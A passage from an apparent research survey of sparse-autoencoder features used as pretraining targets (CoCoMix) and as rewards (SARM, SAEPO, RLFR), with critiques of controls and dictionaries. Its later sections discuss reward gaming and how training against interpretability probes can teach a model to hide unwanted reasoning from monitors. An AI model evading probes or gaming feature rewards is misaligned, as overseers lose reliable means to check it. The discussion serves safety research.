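When the student was smaller than the teacher, GPT-2, distillation did almost as well as CoCoMix, with an average perplexity of 58.5 against 58.2. Distillation helped the larger students less. Partway through training, as they overtook the teacher, they fell behind students trained in the ordinary way.

Tack and colleagues attribute this to errors in the weaker teacher's predictions. Distillation trains the student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities, including the wrong ones, which conflicts with the next-token loss once the student predicts better than the teacher. A feature target is less restrictive because the student can predict that the "web addresses" feature is relevant to GPT-2's prediction and still give its own probability to "website". This seems a plausible reason why CoCoMix works even with a weak teacher.

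They also trained students on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with the same GPT-2 teacher and autoencoder. CoCoMix again had the lowest perplexity, and distillation did worse than ordinary training. The features evidently had some value on text unlike the teacher's training data, though the only result given is a plotted curve.

Two gaps weaken the comparison with distillation. The distillation weight stayed at 0.1 throughout, so CoCoMix has not been compared with the obvious fix of turning distillation off when the student overtakes the teacher. The distilled students had the extra positions only in the 69-million-parameter test, where the teacher was the stronger model. No published comparison separates the benefit of the targets from that of extra computation when the student is stronger than its teacher.

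### Taking the method apart

Tack and colleagues ran most of their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method) on the smallest student with 20 billion tokens. Choosing targets by attribution instead of activation strength let the student reach the same perplexity with 17.5% fewer tokens. The choice of features therefore matters a lot, but attribution also adds information about the next token, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

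Another ablation tested each half of the method separately. Predicting features without inserting anything reduced perplexity modestly, inserting vectors without training them on feature targets did little, and the two together worked best. Some of these comparisons are uneven, because the ordinary model and the prediction-only model had 53 million parameters while the two models with inserted vectors had 69 million. The cleanest comparison in the paper is between the insertion-only model and full CoCoMix, which have the same size, structure and compute and differ only in whether the loss includes the feature targets. Full CoCoMix reached lower perplexity.

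Predicting features without inserting vectors may be more useful in practice than its modest gain suggests. It doesn't double the sequence length, and the layer that predicts features can be discarded after training. For a large student, that would remove nearly all the extra computation. Tack and colleagues also tried adding the compressed vector to the hidden state instead of giving it a separate position, which avoids the longer sequence too. This improved on ordinary training, though by less than full CoCoMix. They compared it with the 53-million-parameter baseline, so some of its advantage may come from the additional weights. Neither version has a published result at 1.38 billion parameters, where the reduction in computation would be greatest.

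Every run used a concept loss weight of 0.1, and the paper doesn't compare other values. *Conceptizer* (2026) compares different weights for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on targets made from groups of related words. A larger weight lowered perplexity at the positions with a concept target but raised it over the text as a whole. CoCoMix has targets at every position, so its trade-off may differ.

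Tack and colleagues also looked for features that the 386-million-parameter student doesn't use. In the matrix that compresses predicted features into a vector, the columns for about 1,900 features (5.8%) had a length below 0.01. They take this as a sign that the student learned to ignore unhelpful features, and suggest that this is why a weak teacher does so little harm.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, probably doesn't explain these short columns by itself. If a feature never appears among the student's highest scores, perhaps because it is dead in the autoencoder, its column receives no gradient and only shrinks. But over this run's 20 billion tokens, the published settings would shrink such a column only to about half its starting length. It would end below 0.01 only if it had started below about 0.02, and Tack and colleagues do not report the starting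 lengths. Counting how often each of the 1,900 features was a target would help to separate features the student didn't use despite training on them from features that were rarely targets.

### Features against whole hidden states

Tack and colleagues ran an ablation that bears directly on whether sparse features are a good unit. They replaced the feature targets with GPT-2's whole hidden state and trained the student to reproduce it, measuring closeness by absolute error, squared error or the angle between the vectors. All three versions gave higher perplexity than feature targets. The researchers suggest that a hidden state contains noise that the autoencoder filters out.

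However, the experiment changed much more than the unit. The feature version is a classification task with four correct answers out of 32,768, and the hidden-state version is a regression on 768 numbers. A two-layer network replaced the linear layer that makes the predictions. The two losses also have different scales, so a weight that suits one may be wrong for the other.

The targets also differ in content. Attribution brings in information about the next token, but the regression student had no equivalent, and that alone might explain its higher perplexity.

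A fairer test would keep the classification task but replace the features with other targets. For example, one could sort GPT-2's hidden states into 32,768 clusters and train the student to predict the cluster number. The natural comparison would be with a student trained on targets chosen by activation strength, since neither target would contain information about the next token. Tack and colleagues already trained that student for the attribution ablation, so only the cluster student would still need training.

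### Missing controls

The most important open question is whether the student benefits from learned concepts or would benefit from almost any additional target of the same form. A useful control has to break the link between a target and its meaning while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Renumbering the features would not do this, because if feature 23,843 became feature 12 everywhere, the student would face the same task.

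*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), whose targets are sets of synonyms, has a control of this kind. It replaces each set with a random set of the same size to test whether varied targets help regardless of meaning. A second control trains an ordinary model on copies of the text with synonyms substituted, to test whether exposure to related words is enough to produce the gain.

Work on speech gives a reason to take random targets seriously. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes BEST-RQ, a method that turns sound into target indices with a random projection and a random codebook, both left untrained. Spark-Audio applies the same steps to the hidden states of Whisper, a trained speech recogniser, and uses the resulting targets to pretrain on up to 13 million hours of audio. These targets come from learned states but use an untrained dictionary. A random dictionary might also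 preserve much of CoCoMix's gain.

| Replacement for the feature targets | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Features from an autoencoder with random weights, chosen by attribution | The dictionary does not have to be learned |
| Four fixed random indices for each possible next token | A second target for the next token is enough |
| The cluster number of the teacher's hidden state | Any discrete description of the text is enough |
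| Features from autoencoders with *k* at 64 or 128 | The quality of the features has little effect |

A test with a stronger teacher than GPT-2 is also missing. Public autoencoders exist for models such as Gemma 2 2B, whose features should cover more than GPT-2's. Because each target belongs to a particular token position, the student would have to use the new teacher's tokenizer, or someone would have to align the two tokenizations. Distillation would also have to be rerun with the new teacher, since it benefits from a better teacher too. In the only case where the teacher was larger than the student, CoCoMix's lead in average perplexity was just 0.3.

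A university group would have enough compute to run the controls with three seeds for each row of the table. Training the smallest student on 20 billion tokens, with the teacher included, should take roughly a day on one current data-centre GPU.

### Steering examples

Tack and colleagues also present CoCoMix as a way to inspect and control a model. They multiplied a chosen feature's predicted score by constants between −10 and 10 in the 386-million-parameter student, amplified the same feature in GPT-2, and compared the text each model produced. Besides web addresses, they show features named for dollars, phones, years and months, politics and law, and an aggressive tone.

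Some examples are convincing. With the dollar feature amplified, the student's sentence about tickets mentioned a price of $25. With the politics feature amplified, a sentence that began with "Latent concept modeling is a" turned to White House policy. Other examples are weaker. Amplifying the phone feature on the same prompt made GPT-2 write about Android, but the student wrote about relational databases. The output that was meant to be aggressive was "thing? I'm not sure what is going on here."

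The qualitative examples show that some indices kept roughly the same meaning in the student as in the teacher, which the concept loss should encourage. They don't measure how reliably steering can control a model, since they include no count of the features or prompts tried, no success rate, and no comparison with random features or with simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

### Later work

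A major conference accepted CoCoMix after peer review, but there appears to be no published independent replication. Later papers tend to cite the method without running it. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) lists it among strategies for pretraining models to reason in their hidden states. Liu and colleagues mention it as related work but use other designs as baselines.

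Liu and colleagues' own model, ConceptLM, predicts entries from a learned codebook instead of sparse features, so its results cannot confirm or refute CoCoMix's, but its controls are still useful. They compared ConceptLM with ordinary models that had two extra layers to match the number of parameters, and it still had lower perplexity on OpenWebText at all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

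The ConceptLM paper also tests the full architecture without its concept losses, at about 160 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens. Perplexity on the main held-out text was 12.64 both with and without the losses, compared with 12.77 for an ordinary model with two extra layers, so the architecture accounts for all of the improvement on that text. Average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 40.3% with the losses. CoCoMix's insertion-only ablation gave the opposite result at 69 million parameters. Repeating it at 1.38 billion, the size behind the 21.5% figure, would show whether the targets still matter at that scale.

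## Using features as rewards

CoCoMix takes its targets from a frozen teacher run on fixed text, so the student can't change them. In reinforcement learning, a model can influence its score because it writes the text being scored, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If the score is a feature's activation, the model can raise it by behaving as intended or by writing something else that activates the feature just as strongly, and training reinforces both equally.

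The damage depends on how hard training pushes. Most methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write π₀(*y*) for the original model's probability of producing the text *y*, *R*(*y*) for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty. The best policy (the usual term for a model in reinforcement learning) is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a feature is meant to track helpfulness. Of the original model's answers, 50% are helpful and have a feature reading of 1, 49.9% are unhelpful and have a reading of 0, and 0.1% are unhelpful but have a reading of 3 because of how they happen to be worded.

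| Penalty weight β | Average reading | Helpful answers | Unhelpful answers with a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 72% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2.71 | 14% | 85% |

Gentle optimisation makes this model more helpful and strong optimisation makes it much less helpful, but the feature's reading rises in both cases. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

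### SARM, a reward model made of features

When no program can check an answer, developers usually train a reward model, a language model that learns from pairs of answers which one people preferred. Its output is a single number with no reasons attached. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features:

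$$r = \sum_i w_i\, c_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

They trained a top-K autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would represent whole statements rather than single words. Then they discarded the layers above, froze the encoder, and trained the layers below the encoder together with the weights *w* on about 80,000 preference pairs. In the version built from Llama 8B, at most 192 features contribute to any score, so a person can list them and look up their names. GPT-4o named the features. One called "calculations and programming" has a positive weight, and one called "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight.

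On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, this version scored 73.6. The next best model in the comparison, built on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, scored 72.5, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. The closest match to SARM is Skywork's reward model, which also starts from Llama 8B and scored 71.8. Most of SARM's lead over it comes from one of six categories, questions with several equally good answers, where SARM scored 79.6 against 71.7. SARM did slightly worse on safety and factuality. Making the score readable evidently did little harm to performance. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained on the same pairs, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

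Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, a control that CoCoMix lacks, lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned directions were useful. The value of *k* hardly mattered. In the extended version, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), a smaller model scored between 62.0 and 62.9 as *k* rose from 48 to 240, whereas moving the autoencoder from layer 7 to layer 14 raised the score from 36.2 to 62.5. The layers beneath the encoder kept training and may have adapted to whichever dictionary they were given.

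Because the reward is a sum, changing one weight affects only the answers on which that feature is active. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the scores of all other answers, as a group, barely changed. However, that group includes both the rejected answers to safety questions and all answers to other questions, so it could hide a rise in the scores of unsafe answers. Comparing how often SARM ranks the safe answer first, before and after the change, would be more informative.

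SARM has only scored existing answers, and nobody has published a policy trained on its scores. One of its positively weighted features is named "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock offer to answer further questions. Training on this reward might make a policy more ethical, or it might only teach the policy to end its answers with such polite offers.

### SAEPO, credit for individual tokens

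Where a program can check the final answer, features can supplement the reward from that check. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and a checker marks the results. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, called its advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each token in those two gets about 1.7 and each token in the others about −0.6. A sound step in a failed attempt therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that follows it.

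SAEPO uses a frozen autoencoder to tell such tokens apart. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, describe the following procedure.

1. Sort the attempts at one problem into right and wrong ones.
2. Encode the policy's hidden state at every token with a BatchTopK autoencoder.
3. Compare each token's code with the codes in every other attempt, giving the closest matches the most weight. Call the average similarity to right attempts *s*⁺ and to wrong attempts *s*⁻.
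4. Take the difference, and shrink it if nearly all the attempts had the same result.
5. Standardise the differences across the batch, multiply by α, and add them to the ordinary advantage.

With *n*₊ right attempts and *n*₋ wrong ones, steps 4 and 5 are

$$S = \frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}\,(s^+ - s^-), \qquad A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \hat{S}$$

where *Ŝ* is the standardised value of *S*. Suppose the word "volume" in one of the six failed attempts has a similarity of 0.8 to the right attempts and 0.6 to the wrong ones. Then *S* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If that is one standard deviation above the batch average, the word's advantage rises from −0.6 to 1.4 at the published setting of α = 2, and training makes the word more likely even though the attempt failed. The feature term is not a small correction. Across tokens it has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the ordinary advantage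 across attempts.

The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts whole attempts instead of single tokens.

| Model | Method | Math, without and with SAEPO | Code, without and with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | GRPO | 35.6%, 38.7% | 8.5%, 9.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GSPO | 36.6%, 39.6% | 7.7%, 8.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | GRPO | 48.4%, 50.0% | 12.1%, 17.7% |
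| Qwen3 4B | GSPO | 47.7%, 50.2% | 13.0%, 16.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | GRPO | 35.3%, 41.9% | 8.3%, 10.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | GSPO | 41.7%, 43.1% | 10.2%, 12.1% |

All 12 averages rose. The largest gain in math, 6.6 points on OLMo, partly reflects a weak baseline, since GSPO reached 41.7% on the same model without features. Some benchmarks are also small. With GRPO on the 1.7B model, seven more correct answers out of 83 on one competition benchmark account for almost half of the average gain. But unlike the CoCoMix experiments, these include repeated runs. Over three random seeds on the 1.7B model, GRPO averaged 36.0% alone and 39.3% with SAEPO, and SAEPO scored higher on every seed. Encoding and comparing the tokens added only 1.4% to the time per training step.

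Reversing the sign of the feature term lowered the same model's math accuracy to 25.5%, so the sign clearly matters. Using raw hidden states in place of the codes gave 36.5%. Zhao and colleagues also trained three encoders of equal size on the model's own math attempts. The sparse autoencoder led to 40.1% accuracy, an autoencoder without the sparsity constraint to 38.5%, and a network trained to predict success to 35.4%. Sparsity seems to help, but the dense autoencoder still achieved roughly two thirds of the sparse one's improvement over plain GRPO. As with SARM, *k* had no clear effect, and accuracy ranged from 36.5% to 38.7% for values from 4 to 64.

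To test what affects the score, they edited single steps in existing attempts. Introducing an error, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average. When the model continued from the edited step, its success rate fell from 74% to 17%. Correcting an error raised the score by 0.16 standard deviations and the success rate from 15% to 32%. The score therefore partly tracks whether a step is correct, but it changes less when an error is corrected than when one is introduced.

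The score also tracks subject matter. In geometry problems, the features with the highest average scores represented concepts such as spheres and volumes, while those with the lowest represented "if", "to" and punctuation. A model could raise its score by using more geometric vocabulary, and the models trained with SAEPO did write longer answers. Because the checker still grades every final answer, such habits should persist only if they don't reduce accuracy too much.

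The paper's theoretical analysis makes this precise. Averaged over many attempts, the feature term moves the model in the direction

$$d = \alpha\,(g + R)$$

Here *g* is the direction that raises a weighted success rate, in which some problems count more than others, and *R* comes from whatever the score measures besides the chance of success. A small step is sure to raise the weighted success rate if *R* is shorter than *g*, but Zhao and colleagues do not claim that *R* is always shorter. Errors that affect every possible next token equally add nothing to *R*, for the same reason that attribution effects average to zero over all next tokens.

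### RLFR, rewards from probes

In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire went further and made internal readings the main reward. Its method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), aims to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model states as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" more broadly than sparse autoencoder research does. The method takes its readings from probes trained on labelled examples and uses no sparse autoencoder. RLFR therefore provides evidence about rewarding internal signals in general, but no direct evidence about sparse features.

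The model, Gemma 3 12B, answered questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified and judged the factual claims in those answers, and the probes learned to predict its judgements from Gemma's hidden states. One probe finds the claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is their grade multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

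The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processes the policy's text, so during training the policy can change its reward only by changing what it writes.

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, with the probes still running and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 points of this come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the answer as the model writes it, which makes later claims more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's blog post on the paper, reports that inserting corrections reduced later errors by 24.9% in the original model, without any reinforcement learning. Much of the 58% therefore comes from monitoring and correcting answers, which does not require using a feature as a reward.

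The 10% improvement doesn't seem to come from evasive answers. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge would have cost about $344,000. However, Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final results. The researchers checked many judgements by hand, but a consistent error in Gemini's judgements could still raise both the reward and the measured success.

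### High readings without better results

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features as a reward for Octo, a model that controls a robot, in simulation. The features varied with the task and its phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The robot then considered several candidate movements at each point and carried out the one with the highest feature reward. This raised the reward far above that of randomly chosen movements, but the robot completed only one of four episodes, while Octo's normal procedure completed all four.

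Four episodes are very few. Two equally good procedures with five successes between them in eight episodes would split those successes this unevenly about one time in seven. The controls are more informative. Sampling several movements without the feature reward succeeded three times in four, while choosing movements at random or by random features succeeded once, the same as choosing by the selected features. The study involved no training, so the model could not adapt to the reward, and selecting for high readings was enough to break the link between high readings and success.

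A second study shows how a feature can have the wrong meaning before anyone optimises it. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts. When they kept only the features that best distinguished the two groups, the groups formed clearly separate clusters. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for well-separated ones, was 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all the features. This separation alone does not show that the selected features represented good reasoning.

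But the two groups also differed in form. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the others, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A classifier using only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance of ranking a random high-reward attempt above a random one from the other group, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier based on the words of the text reached about 0.84. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text could not separate the groups at all.

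Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence for "mostly" is weak. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and removing the words that mark a final answer lowered the text classifier's AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83, so other differences in vocabulary must also matter. Either way, a model rewarded for these features could learn to finish and box its answers without reasoning any better.

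SAEPO could have a similar problem, because it also contrasts right attempts with wrong ones. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in topic, but wrong attempts may still be unfinished more often than right ones. Comparing only complete attempts of similar length would show how much of the signal remains.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Ordinary tests will reveal a reward that fails in the way the robot's did. Critics of Goodfire's work worry more about losing the ability to see what a model is doing. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, describes how this could happen through the "most forbidden technique". Developers detect unwanted reasoning inside a model and penalise it, and the model learns to do the same reasoning in a form the detector misses. The detector then finds nothing wrong, and the developers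 can no longer rely on it to check the model.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Thomas McGrath, accepts that in simple designs, where training adjusts a model directly through a probe, the model learns to fool the probe. McGrath also expects that deleting a concept's direction from the training gradient will fail if the data still teaches that concept, because the model will find another way to represent it. This is another reason to doubt that removing unsafe concepts from CoCoMix's targets would make the student safer.

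Goodfire's essay proposes training designs that avoid opposing what the model is meant to learn. In its example, a model trains on math solutions written in pirate speech, and the aim is for it to learn the math without the pirate speech. Multiplying each sparse autoencoder feature's activation by the gradient along its direction shows how strongly the text pushes on "math" and on "pirate". CoCoMix uses essentially the same product to choose targets. Goodfire says algorithms for learning one without the other exist but does not describe them in the essay, so RLFR is the better test of its position.

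RLFR's main safeguard is the frozen copy. The training gradient cannot pass through the probe, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for rearranging its hidden states to suit the probe. But the policy can still write text that the frozen copy misreads, as in the example with β. Reducing that risk depends on the probe's accuracy, the scores for legibility and relevance, and stopping before the optimisation becomes too strong.

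Prasad and colleagues report two tests. If training had taught the model to hide false claims from the probes, the probes should work less well on the trained model's hidden states than on the frozen copy's. They chose among corrections equally well on both, although this comparison used only one random seed. The second test increased the selection pressure by using the probes to choose the best of up to 256 corrections from the original model. Success, as judged by Gemini, kept rising as the number of corrections grew, and ended nearly 15 percentage points above what Gemma achieved by grading its own corrections in words. The robot study applied the same kind of pressure and found no benefit.

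The critics' prediction is about stronger optimization pressure than this, so testing it would require training well beyond RLFR's 360 steps and plotting the probe's reading against an independent measure of the behavior. If the critics are right, the reading will keep improving after the behavior has stopped improving. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization might change their result. Hallucinations are also a relatively easy case because someone can look up the facts. For a behavior such as deception, there may be no independent measure good enough to show when the probe has failed.

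Another proposal, from McGrath, is to use methods that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and reserve more compute-intensive ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for testing it afterwards. This works only if the methods fail in different ways. Goodfire notes that the most successful current tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so one change in the model could make several of them give wrong results. It describes all these solutions as hypothetical.

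Others see a case for researching these methods but don't endorse using them. Neel Nanda, who has worked on such methods, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it would be a mistake not to find out whether they help. He is unsure whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and thinks they would be hard to fit into how companies now train those models. A participant in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* expects some ways of connecting internal signals to rewards to be harmful and others to be good, and thinks the field lacks a theory for telling them apart.

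RLFR shows that a model can be trained on an internal signal without ruining that signal. But it tested only one behavior in one model for a few hundred steps, which is not enough to establish that a monitor can safely also serve as a reward. Developers who rely on a monitor should therefore keep it out of training for now.

### Drift

A feature's reading can also become inaccurate when training puts no pressure on it. An autoencoder learns the directions that one set of weights uses, and those directions can shift when further training changes the weights. Suppose a concept's direction is (1, 0) when the autoencoder is trained and moves to (0.8, 0.6) after the model is trained further. The concept's feature now reads 0.8 instead of 1, and may fall below its threshold. A feature that points along (0, 1) now reads 0.6, although its own concept is absent. Goodfire lists this drift among the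 hardest open problems in using interpretability during training.

Zhao and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning affected the autoencoder's reconstructions by giving the 1.7B model the same texts before and after training. On math, the cosine similarity between hidden states and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932 with GRPO and 0.940 with GSPO. On code, it fell from 0.952 to 0.945 with GRPO and 0.949 with GSPO. They call the decrease modest, but in the worst case, GRPO on math, the share of a hidden state's squared length missing from the reconstruction grew from about 8% to 13%. This share is roughly one minus the squared cosine.

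Of the 1,000 features most often active before training, 94% to 97% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. That is reassuring about common features, but the dictionary has 65,536 features, and the ones people care about most may be rare. A feature can also be active as often as before while its meaning changes. Repeating the naming tests on the trained model would detect this.

SARM's features may drift more, because its training deliberately changes the layers beneath the frozen encoder. Zhang and colleagues wait until after that training to collect the texts they use to name the features, so the names describe the features of the finished reward model, not the ones the autoencoder originally found in Llama.

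There are three main ways to arrange the model and its reader, the autoencoder or probe that supplies the signal.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher with its own reader (CoCoMix, RLFR) | The student's training cannot change the teacher's hidden states | The teacher may misread new kinds of text, and must run alongside the student |
| Frozen reader on the model in training (SARM, SAEPO) | It reads what the model currently represents, without a second model | The readings drift as the weights change |
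| Reader retrained along the way | It can follow the changing hidden states | Features can change their meaning, and probes need new labels |

None of these methods retrains its reader while the language model trains. Retraining would be fairly simple for SAEPO, which only compares codes within a batch, so it wouldn't matter if a new dictionary numbered its features differently. Training time is a bigger obstacle. The 1.7B model's autoencoder took 8.1 GPU-hours to train, longer than the 6.4-hour GRPO run that used it, though starting from the old autoencoder should take less time.

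SARM would have to relearn its weights after such a change, and CoCoMix's target indices would lose their meaning. An autoencoder retrained from scratch would also lack many of the old features, judging by Paulo and Belrose's test with different seeds. Starting from the old dictionary, or freezing a core of it as Martin-Linares and Ling do, should preserve more of them. For RLFR, retraining the probes would require the expensive grader to label new text each time.

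A frozen teacher is the safest starting point for a reward because it removes one source of error. Its readings still need checking as the student's writing changes, since the probes in RLFR were trained on the original model's answers. Independently grading a small sample of new text every few hundred steps would show whether the readings still match the behavior. The same sample could test a second probe that reads the student's own hidden states and isn't used in the reward.

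## Choosing between sparse features and other units

CoCoMix takes its targets from a sparse autoencoder, but its procedure would work with any numbered list of targets. By late 2026 researchers had built models and tools around several other kinds of unit. Some models learn a codebook from their own hidden states. Others train on concepts that an annotation model has marked in the text. Still others learn sparse concepts by predicting text instead of reconstructing a hidden state. The largest of these models has 8.9 billion parameters and trained on 5.73 trillion tokens, nearly 29 times as many as the longest CoCoMix run used.

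### What a unit has to do

A good unit of supervision meets five requirements, though the last applies only when people need to look inside the model.

- The student can predict it from the text so far.
- Learning to predict it makes the student better at its actual task.
- It keeps its meaning when someone retrains whatever produced it.
- The model uses it, so that changing it changes the output.
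- A person can read it.

A concept target can be predictable, stable and readable without teaching the student much. For example, a student would learn almost nothing from the feature "the current token is a full stop". The arbitrary targets proposed earlier as a control for CoCoMix would be unreadable, but they might still help.

Sparse features meet the listed criteria fairly well. They come from unannotated text, many are readable, and at CoCoMix's *k* of 32, most GPT-2 features reappear under a different random seed. Training on them also helped the smallest CoCoMix student more than inserting untrained vectors did. They have the mixing and absorption problems described earlier, but two other objections are more basic and concern whether any dictionary of directions is the right list of concepts.

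### No canonical dictionary

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough sparse autoencoder might find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested that idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones.

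The completeness test used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If the smaller dictionary already covers the feature, the error rises because the reconstruction now includes the same part of the hidden state twice. For example, a perfect reconstruction of the hidden state (1, 0) becomes (2, 0).

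Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted features by similarity, counting a feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every feature in the smaller dictionary. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features were new compared with the dictionary half its size. One new feature responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger one.

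The 0.7 rule is rough because a feature that combines three perpendicular concepts equally has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new without adding a concept. But adding features below the threshold tended to lower the error, which adding a combination of existing features usually would not. The error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.33 with 24,576 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. CoCoMix's dictionary of 32,768 features, trained on the same model, is therefore probably incomplete too.

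The Einstein experiment mentioned earlier tested whether features are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first. It had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. For example, it split a feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the names of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. So a larger dictionary adds some concepts that a smaller one lacks, but it also combines concepts that the smaller one represents separately.

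The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so a large part of a feature like "Einstein" may not be a sum of simpler features. The experiments also cover only two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Still, they make it seem unlikely that there is one correct dictionary size.

For training targets, a missing concept matters more than the lack of a unique dictionary. The student learns from only one dictionary, so it doesn't matter that another would have divided the text differently. But a concept missing from that dictionary can never be a target, and a concept fused with others can be a target only in combination with them. A larger dictionary also gives the student less practice on each feature. On average, tripling the dictionary's size makes each feature a target a third as often.

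### Concepts that lie on curves

Apart from the block-sparse design, every dictionary discussed so far assumes that a concept is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) argue that many concepts are instead curved surfaces, or manifolds. They filled sentence templates with days, ages, temperatures and colours and examined the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a ring and the colours a bowl. When they moved a hidden state along the curve from the average "Wednesday" to the average "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

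A sparse autoencoder can capture such a shape, meaning that a small fixed group of features spans the space the shape lies in and reconstructs every point on it. It can also tile the shape, with each feature covering one patch. Bhalla and colleagues call the intermediate case dilution, in which many overlapping features cover the shape and no small group accounts for it.

Top-K autoencoders with 512 features were first trained on artificial hidden states built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. They captured the shapes best with *k* near 4. With a smaller *k*, they broke shapes into fragments, and with a larger *k*, many redundant features were active at each point. Five designs, including top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, were also trained on Llama, with *k* from 64 to 256. None captured the shapes compactly. To represent calendar years, most designs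 learned some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active once a decade, and others that tracked the decade.

Top-K selection limits the number of active features, which favors giving each day of the week its own feature over representing the days with shared features. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, seven features, one per day, can reconstruct any day with a single active feature. Because activations can't be negative, shared features need at least three directions to cover the circle, for example 120 degrees apart. Three shared features take up fewer dictionary entries, but most days then need two active features.

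Fragments make it hard for a person to see the whole concept. For CoCoMix, it is less clear which units are better, because its targets are feature indices without strengths. Suppose Monday lies on the first of the three shared directions. Tuesday and Wednesday then both activate the first and second features, and only the strengths distinguish them. If every active feature became a target, the seven days would produce only four different sets of targets. One feature per day would give each day its own target, but the loss would then penalize predicting Tuesday instead of Wednesday as much as predicting an unrelated concept, such as French poetry. In both cases, the student doesn't learn from its targets that Tuesday is next to Wednesday.

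A loss could give partial credit for a neighbouring feature on the same curve, if someone knew which features belonged together. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups by recording only whether each feature is on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1) and fitting

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j$$

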